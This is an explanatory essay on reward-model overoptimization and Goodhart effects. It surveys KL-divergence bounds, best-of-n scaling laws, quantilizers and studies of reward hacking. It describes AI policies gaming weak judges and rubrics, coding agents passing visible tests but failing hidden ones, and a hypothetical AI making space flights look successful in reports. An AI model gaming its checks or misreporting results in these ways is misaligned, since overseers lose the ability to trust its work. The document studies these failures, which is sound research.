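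Training can also work far better than the bound predicts because of what the base model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight math problems. With so few, the margin is 0.48 for a single change fixed in advance, and it passes 1 for a change of about a dozen bits. Yet a Qwen model with extra math pretraining gained 29.7 points on a separate math test by the time its training reward leveled off. A Llama model with twice as many parameters gained 10.8 points, although its training reward leveled off sooner, after 55 steps compared with 302 for the Qwen model.

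Rahman and colleagues also ran a version of the random-label experiment, replacing up to 90 percent of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. On math, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast as it did with correct answers. This is a weaker test than random labels, because the model already tended to give these wrong answers. On math and science, Qwen kept its gains with up to 70 percent of the answers wrong, while Llama's results got worse from 50 percent. A Llama base model did learn from eight problems, and from a mostly wrong answer key, after further pretraining on math text and training on worked reasoning, neither of which changed its number of parameters.

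Description length comes closer than VC dimension to what Garrabrant wanted, because it depends on the option that the search returns, so two searches of the same class can get different values. It also relates directly to Yudkowsky's bits of optimization. Among changes drawn at random from the prior, the share that score at least as well as the chosen change can't be smaller than that change's own probability. Its bits of optimization are therefore at most about its description length, and may be far fewer. If a quarter of random changes score at least as well, a change with a 1,000-bit description represents only two bits of optimization.

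But description length doesn't measure how much searching took place. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the teacher may search a space of any size, because only the student's final description counts. A change with a short description can also have a large effect on behavior, as the 26-byte change shows.

The bound also takes the checker as given, whether it is a program or a learned reward model. In a reply to Kosoy, David Manheim noted that learning theory doesn't address the causal kind of Goodhart effect, such as an AI system that makes space flights look successful in reports instead of making them succeed. Suppose a coding checker accepts programs that just print the expected outputs, and a short change can teach the model this trick. The bound then guarantees that the trick will keep earning rewards on new prompts.

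## Searching against a learned reward model

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is helpful. For tasks that a program can't check, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the true value is what people would think of each answer if they judged it themselves. This involves two searches, each with its own option class. Training picks one reward model from all those the network could represent. A second search uses that model's scores to pick answers, or a policy for writing them.

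Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$. They assume that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

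The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI reports that this method, with 64 answers per question, beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, possibly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Best-of-$n$ sampling compares a known number of options and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, so there is no obvious number of options to count.

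### From counting options to measuring movement

KL divergence applies to both methods. Let $Q$ be the distribution of answers before the search and $P$ the distribution after it. The KL divergence is

$$d=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{P}{Q}\right],$$

the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. (This $d$ has nothing to do with VC dimension.) Suppose a search restricts a model to answers that originally had a total probability of 1 in 1,000, without changing their relative odds. Each remaining answer is then 1,000 times as probable as before, and $d$ is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. That equals 10 bits, so in this case KL divergence is Yudkowsky's measure in different units.

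Now suppose the proxy's error $\varepsilon$ is normal over the original answers, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $s$,

$$s\,\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon]-d=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{e^{s\varepsilon}Q}{P}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{e^{s\varepsilon}Q}{P}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{s\varepsilon}]=\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm curves downward, so an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. In the next step $P$ cancels, which leaves an average over the original answers. Rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon]\le d/s+s\sigma^2/2$. The corresponding expression for the best of $N$ noisy options was $\ln N/s+s\sigma^2/2$, so $d$ has simply taken the place of $\ln N$. Choosing the best $s$ gives

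$$\mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon]\le\sigma\sqrt{2d}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d$ has a simple formula. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the model's answers that score lower. The ranks of ordinary answers are spread evenly, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which works out to

$$d=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

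For $n=1{,}000$, the KL divergence is 5.91 nats, which gives a bound of $3.44\sigma$ on the average error. Counting options gives a bound of $3.72\sigma$, and the exact figure is $3.24\sigma$. For a million answers, the KL bound is $5.06\sigma$, the counting bound is $5.26\sigma$, and the exact figure is $4.86\sigma$. So when the options are independent samples, the logarithm of the class size and the KL divergence are nearly the same measure, but the KL divergence gives a slightly tighter bound.

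The formula assumes that ties are negligible. If the top-scoring answer to a question has a probability of one half, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, but the formula gives 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs examples with few possible answers in which the formula is badly wrong, and gives a better estimate.

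Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the square-root bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound can fail for heavier tails, as it did for noisy options. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses that the bound is only an upper limit. A search reaches it only by selecting for error alone, but selecting for a high proxy score also selects for true value. If errors and true values are independent, normal and equally spread out, a policy that gets the highest possible average score for its KL divergence raises the average of each by $\sigma\sqrt d$, about 71 percent of the limit. Under those assumptions, true value would keep rising as long as the search continued.

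### When the true score turned down

In practice it doesn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline using GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" score, as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they searched for high proxy scores with both methods and tracked the gold score.

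The gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fit the curves well, with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=\alpha\sqrt d-\beta d,\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=\sqrt d\,\bigl(\alpha-\beta\ln\sqrt d\bigr).$$

The first formula peaks at $\sqrt d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The $\alpha$ term grows as the square root of the KL divergence, as the bound does. They attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the search moves toward answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

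More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value, and a developer learns about these values only from $M$ comparisons. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt, the developer knows something about roughly $2pM$ candidates at most, and the rest are no better than a random guess. The average gain in true value is therefore at most

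$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the spread of true values. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the second quantity is 5.3 nats, and moving the policy further than that can't raise the limit. A count of options and a KL divergence appear side by side in one formula, and whichever is smaller sets the limit.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and took the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ 99.2, so the data hardly distinguish them. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other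 answer. All the test answers were new, so the proxies could only have succeeded by using similarities between answers, which the theory leaves out. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain why the curve fits so well.

### Equal movement, unequal damage

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same results. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning had therefore improved the gold score less and also damaged it less. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good way to track one method over time but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

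A policy can move a long way in KL divergence without affecting its score. If a model used 1,000 greetings equally often and training made it always use the same one, this alone would add 6.9 nats. Counting options has the same defect, since it treats a million paint shades as a million designs. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy near its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

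The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger proxy gap at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$ sampling. This counts against a simple version of Garrabrant's hunch that local search makes worse use of an imperfect proxy than sampling does.

In the toy experiment inspired by Garrabrant's question, gradient search did worse on the true function than random sampling at equal proxy scores, but it did better when the proxy matched the true function's slopes. As a check, the researchers replaced gradient search with picking the best of 100 random points by proxy score. At equal proxy scores, the selected points were no better or worse on the true function than single random points.

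We should expect this, because sampling picks a winner by its proxy score alone, so a winner with a given score is a typical random point with that score. More sampling changes which scores the search reaches, but not the average true value of points with a given score. Gradient search has no such guarantee, because it also depends on the proxy's shape around each point. Maxwell suggested picturing errors as narrow spikes with broad bases. Random points seldom land on a tip, but a gradient search that starts anywhere on the base will climb to it. If the proxy has the right slopes, though, a step that raises the proxy score will usually raise true value too.

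Manheim and another commenter doubted that we can learn much from random functions about realistic proxies, which usually fail because somebody overlooked a cause or a way to game the measure. The experiment is still a clear counterexample, because both searches covered the same ten-dimensional space and used the same proxy, so nobody could have predicted from the size of the class or the proxy score which search would find better points.

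### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from the search. If the capacity of the policy class measured optimization power, the larger policy should have exploited the reward model more. Gao and colleagues had expected it to over-optimize sooner, but the KL bound gives no reason to expect this, because it depends on how far a policy moves, not on how many parameters it has.

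Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two sizes are little evidence for a rule, but later researchers relied on the result. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of policy. Several experiments from 2026 test it more widely.

The clearest support comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to answer medical questions, using a fairly weak language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. For policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger checker and the 7-billion-parameter policy, it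 stayed between 15 and 21 percent and didn't rise.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school math problems. The reward came from a language model judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table gives the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
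|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.4% | 80.2% |

Tripling the size of the policy made little consistent difference, but using a larger Qwen judge made a big difference. Equal KL divergence didn't mean equal damage here either. The smaller policy reached 30 percent exploitation of the 3-billion-parameter judge after moving 5 to 7 nats, while the larger policy moved about 14 to 16 nats to reach that rate against the 7-billion-parameter judge. Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the difference in ability between judge and policy.

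In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating but peaked at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. This suggests that large policies can run into a judge's weaknesses sooner. That is in tension with Gao and colleagues' result but doesn't directly contradict it, because they measured the peak in KL divergence rather than steps, and the largest policy may simply have moved further from its starting point with each step. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout the range.

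In other experiments, bigger or more capable models exploited their rewards less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking declined with model size, but the lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, was still 11.9 percent. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on visible tests and on hidden ones that required the whole program to work. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the more capable ones had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. A larger policy class contains more honest solutions as well as more ways to cheat, and a capable model is more likely to find an honest solution.

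Policy size can matter in another way in direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. One network then serves as both policy and reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with the policy's win rate in place of the gold score. The smaller class was again more vulnerable to overoptimization, and smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length.

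### The capacity of the reward model

Uniform convergence applies to reward models much as it does to classifiers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) splits a reward model's excess error into the same three pieces used earlier for regret. It bounds the first and third using the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions that give the difference between two answers' scores. For reward models that are a weighted sum of fixed features, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) bounds the complexity by $B/\sqrt m$, where $B$ limits the overall size of the weights and $m$ is the number of comparisons. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, and with $B=10$ and 90,000 comparisons it is 0.033.

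By this reasoning, a larger class of reward models should need more data to be equally reliable. Yet larger reward models held up better under optimization in experiments by Gao, Raychev, Wang and their colleagues. In Raychev and colleagues' main comparison, the gains from larger verdict-only judges continued even when the judge had more than three times as many parameters as the policy. Rademacher complexity bounds only the error that comes from having too few comparisons. Even the best reward model in a class can have a large error if the class is too simple to represent what people want, and a bigger network can reduce that error.

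A more serious limitation is that these bounds cover only answers from the same source as the training pairs, usually the language model before optimization. Suppose a reward model is right about all answers from that source except for one in 10,000, which it rates above everything else. The highest-rated of 1,000 answers will be one of these overrated ones about 10 percent of the time, and the highest-rated of 10,000 about 63 percent of the time. A developer who tested the reward model on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss the problem.

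Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this into a bound. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the retrained model's excess loss on the current policy's answers is at most

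$$4W\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F)+WC\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal F$ is the class of score differences, $C$ limits the loss on any one comparison, and $W$ is the largest weight. A pair's weight is the product of the factors by which its two answers' probabilities have changed. The number of comparisons and the capacity of the reward model still matter, but $W$ can outweigh both. Best-of-10 sampling can make an answer ten times as probable, so a pair can have a weight of up to 100. Since the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, offsetting a weight of 100 would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. If every word in a 500-word answer becomes 1 percent more probable, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as probable, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 21,000.

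Without the reweighting, even unlimited data may not be enough. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned to favor long answers because longer ordinary answers were better. If the class can express only a simple preference for length, more ordinary answers will support that preference, and an optimized policy will write longer and longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues show that the best reward model for the original answers generally isn't the best one for the new policy's answers. Their correction improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, although they retrained the reward model only occasionally, not after each update. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly analyzes the error from this shift and the error from limited data separately.

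Accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore rank reward models in the wrong order. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, which may have favored judges of the same kind. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the verdict-only judge's policy 42 times, close to an even split.

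Best-of-$n$ sampling isolates the shift because it leaves the policy unchanged. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a search of at most 5.2 nats. On grade-school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

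Yu and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to the math problems. It predicted poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the prediction error from each answer's reward. With the penalty, choosing among 512 answers gave 81.1 percent accuracy on the math problems and 11.0 percent on the harder problems. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1 percent on the harder problems. The number of options was the same in every case, but theVmethods differed in how strongly they favored answers on which the reward model was unreliable.

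### Setting the strength of the search

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using a generalization bound to decide how hard to search. He starts from quantilizers, an idea associated with Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of options, such as the plans a person might make, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ by proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, so a smaller $q$ means a stronger search.

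A quantilizer makes no option more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was under the base distribution. So if the proxy's average error is at most $k$ over the base distribution, it is at most $k/q$ over the quantilizer's choices. The value of $k$ could come from a bound based on Rademacher complexity, in which case the reward model's capacity determines how strong a search it can support.

Suppose, for example, that the proxy scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction $q$ has an average score of $1-q/2$, so its average true value is at least

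$$1-\frac q2-\frac kq.$$

This guarantee is highest at $q=\sqrt{2k}$, so a better proxy, which has a smaller $k$, justifies a harder search. If $k$ is 0.01, the best choice is the top 14 percent, a search of 2.0 nats, which guarantees a true value of 0.86. If $k$ is 0.0001, the best choice is the top 1.4 percent, a search of 4.3 nats, which guarantees 0.99.

The guarantee is cautious because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. With $k=0.01$ and $q=0.01$, it allows an average error of 1, which rules out nothing. If the errors were normal with the same average size, the KL bound would limit the average error to about 0.04. Gillen's version is more general. His proxy is a probability distribution over possible value functions, and the rule maximizes the true value under the worst one that the bound allows. The result is often a quantilizer, but it may leave out the highest-scoring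 options if their values are too uncertain.

One commenter objected that classical learning theory fails for neural networks. A loose bound would make the search weaker than necessary. Gillen cites an error bound of about 16 percent for an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8 percent. If the provable $k$ in the example were too high by the same factor, the quantilizer would have to use the top 42 percent, and the guarantee would drop from 0.86 to 0.58. Gillen answers that developers can set aside some data and estimate the error directly. That would probably work better, but developers would then not need to know the reward model's capacity.

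Choosing the base distribution is a harder problem. Alexander Turner and Garrett Baker, two other alignment researchers, questioned how to choose both the distribution and the value of $q$. Gillen suggests a distribution that imitates people, because developers can collect evaluations of what people do. Under a uniform distribution over all possible plans, useful plans would be extremely rare. If only one in a million were useful, $q$ would have to be about a millionth, and the average error would have to be smaller still. A bound on the average error also does not account for mistakes in the evaluations themselves, which no amount of data would remove.

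Plans with many steps raise the same difficulty as the long horizons discussed earlier. A system that picked from the top half of its options at each step could double a bad plan's probability each time, making the plan about a million times as probable after 20 steps. Gillen proposes fixing $q$ for the whole plan and then sampling each action given the earlier ones, which keeps the total factor at $1/q$. He demonstrated the method only in toy examples, and says a practical version would need a fast way to estimate how much to favor each plan.

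A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximizes the proxy without limit. Gillen suggests penalizing plans that gain unusual amounts of power, and a commenter pointed to then-unpublished work by Alex Appel on quantilizers that avoid this problem. Limiting the search has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. But Gillen concedes that any such limit makes a system less capable, so the people who run the system will be tempted to remove the limit.

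## Optimizing a proxy that leaves part of the goal out

More data brings a sample average closer to the truth, but counting the nails in more factories doesn't turn the count into a measure of useful nails. When a proxy leaves something out, an option's gap has two parts. Let $U_n(f)$ be the option's score on $n$ cases and $U(f)$ the score it would get with unlimited data. Then

$$U_n(f)-V(f)=[U_n(f)-U(f)]+[U(f)-V(f)].$$

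Capacity bounds limit the sampling error, $U_n(f)-U(f)$. For a million options, the margin was 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases, and it would be 0.94 points with 100,000. The difference $U(f)-V(f)$ is misspecification. If the proxy overrates an option by 30 points because it ignores nail size, it will still overrate that option by 30 points with 100,000 cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* lists three reasons why training falls short of its stated objective: the class may not contain the best model, the data are limited, and the search is imperfect. Misspecification would remain even without these three problems.

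In the reply to Kosoy that raised the example of misleading space-flight reports, David Manheim also said that learning theory deals with models that are too simple and, to some extent, with the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. But besides causal effects, it leaves out changes of regime, where a relationship that held in all the data stops holding. For example, if everyone in the data is starving, more food is always better, and a larger sample only makes that rule look more certain without showing that eating can become harmful.

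John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, began from Maxwell's point that selecting hard on a proxy is usually still worthwhile if noise is its only flaw. He argued that the harm comes from trade-offs that the proxy ignores. Suppose the value of a factory's nails depends on their number, size and strength, and planners reward number. Rewarding number works well for deciding how many machines to install, because machines affect value only through the number of nails. It works badly for choosing a mold, because a smaller mold makes more nails but smaller ones.

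Even then, optimizing the proxy needn't do harm. If the mold was far too large, shrinking it improves both number and size. Wentworth answers that people in most organizations have already made the improvements available without a tradeoff, so any further gain in number has to make something else worse. A factory obsessed with quality might still benefit from a push for quantity, up to a point.

A commenter put the argument in geometric form. Let $x$ be quantity and $y$ be quality, and suppose the factory can reach any point with $x^2+y^2\le 1$ and the true value is $x+y$. A manager who maximizes $x$ alone ends up at $(1,0)$, where the true value is 1. The true value is highest, at about 1.41, when $x$ and $y$ are both about 0.71. A manager who starts at $(0,0)$ therefore gains 1, while one who starts at the best point loses about 0.41, even though the class, the proxy and the final choice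 are the same.

Here, the gap between the proxy score and the true value doesn't measure the harm from optimizing the proxy. At $(1,0)$ both are 1, so the gap is zero, but the regret is 0.41. The largest gap in the class is at $(0,-1)$, which nobody maximizing $x$ would choose.

### The largest gap and the distance moved

Wahi's ordering of classes still holds when the proxy is misspecified. Adding options to a class can never shrink the largest gap between the proxy and the goal, whatever causes the errors.

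When the proxy leaves out part of the goal, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity no longer bound the largest gap between the proxy and the true value. Sampling errors average out, so the largest gap in a small class shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Errors from misspecification don't average out, and the largest gap can be 1 in a class of two options and 0 in a class of a million. Finding that gap would require knowing the true values, which the proxy was supposed to replace.

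The KL bound on the average error still holds, since its proof doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Wahi gives a version for errors that lie within a range of width $M$. If a policy is at KL divergence $d$ from its starting point, its gap differs from the starting gap by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. This is the earlier bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ with $\sigma$ set to $M/2$.

Wahi uses an example with three possible outputs to show that a search which can move further is not necessarily more dangerous. The starting policy picks each output a third of the time. All three are worth 0, but the proxy gives the second one a score of 1. Class A contains the starting policy and one that picks the outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Class B contains the starting policy and one with probabilities 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15.

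The new policy in class A is much further from the starting policy than the new policy in class B, with a KL divergence of 0.280 compared with 0.013. But it gives the overrated output less probability, so the largest gap in class A is still the starting policy's 1/3, while the largest gap in class B is 0.4. Both classes contain two policies, so counting them doesn't distinguish A from B either. Every output is worth 0, so no policy has any regret and the example is only about gaps.

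Wahi's other example has five outputs and does involve losses:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi compares three ways of searching. Flexible reweighting can produce any distribution over the outputs and trades proxy reward against KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses up to 4,096 samples. The third method, a stand-in for editing a prompt, can only shift probability a limited amount along one fixed direction, toward the bottom or top of the list of outputs. The starting policy's true reward is 0.31.

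| Method | Peak true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited shift | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limited method is the safest under proxy A because it can't concentrate entirely on output e. Under proxy B it falls from 0.31 to 0.04, which is worse than flexible reweighting. Distance from the starting policy again doesn't predict this failure, since the limited method ends 1.22 nats away under proxy A, where it does well, and only 0.44 nats away under proxy B.

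These are exact calculations for a made-up case, and Wahi ran no experiments on language models. The final values also depend on where each search stops. Proxy B is a strange choice because its correlation with the true reward over the starting policy's outputs is −0.43, compared with +0.93 for proxy A. The example shows that a small class gives no protection against a proxy that is negatively correlated with the true reward from the start, but it doesn't show that a small class fails with the kind of proxy a careful designer would pick.

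Wahi also describes a working system in which an automatic process revised a prompt to raise a language model judge's approval rate. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, the share of explanations it approved rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A revision like this can be short enough for a description-length bound to guarantee that the approval rate will stay high.

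### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Since a gap between the proxy and the true reward can be harmless, one might require only that the proxy never rank the worse of two policies higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this condition. It calls a proxy hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

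Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a clean kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more.

The robot has only eight fixed policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. The two-room proxy is safe for these policies but becomes hackable once the robot can choose among them at random. Cleaning just the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

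Skalse and colleagues prove that this generally happens. If the robot may use any stochastic policy, one that can choose actions at random, then every proxy is hackable unless it gives all policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions that rank policies differently therefore point in different directions in the space of these frequencies. Some small change in the frequencies raises one while lowering the other, and the theorem requires only that the set of allowed policies leave room for that change.

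Skalse and colleagues show that even a tiny region of policies leaves room for reward hacking, so restricting the search to policies that are almost optimal or almost deterministic doesn't prevent it. Hackability therefore doesn't increase gradually with the size of a policy class.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, they show that there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the true reward gradually changes into its opposite, two policies must eventually swap places in the ranking, and they tie just before they swap. The reward at that moment is a safe proxy because it ignores one difference between policies and reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem is missing a condition. If the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and the proxy becomes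 constant. This exception is rare and easy to rule out.

A neural network on a real computer can represent only finitely many policies, so the theorem for finite policy sets technically applies. But the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that a developer's existing proxy is safe. The more densely the policies fill the space, the closer a safe proxy has to be to the true reward.

A hackable proxy can also be harmless. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy is hackable because it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. But cleaning all three rooms still scores highest on the proxy and is the best policy, so a perfect search has zero regret. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It treats a good policy with a low proxy score as seriously as a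 bad policy with a high one, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change. They suggest counting only reversals above a certain size.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a guarantee for planners whose model of the world is wrong. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001. If the planner looks no more than about 33 steps ahead, then no policy can earn over 1 more total reward than another in the model but over 1 less in reality. This holds for every set of policies, however large, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy and the planning horizon, not on the capacity of the policy set.

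### Larger agents with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, explicitly linked capacity to optimization power, which they defined as the "effective search space of policies the agent has access to". They varied it in four simulators, where an agent controlled some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

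| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Did true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on smooth acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
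| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes |

True reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy reward had the right terms but the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it replaced, omitted or added a term, or measured only part of the road. This pattern fits Wentworth's argument, but nine cases is a small sample.

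When the reward was average speed, small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly and let a car merge from the ramp. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it also raised the average commute time because people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

Pan and colleagues varied four things, including network size, and not all of them change the class. Finer control over the car's acceleration makes more policies available. In the traffic simulator, it lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so the drop could not be detected from the proxy score. More accurate infection data in the COVID simulator had a similar but weaker effect. Longer training searches the same class further, so a measure of the class alone would not capture its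 effect. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such fall with that kind of fault.

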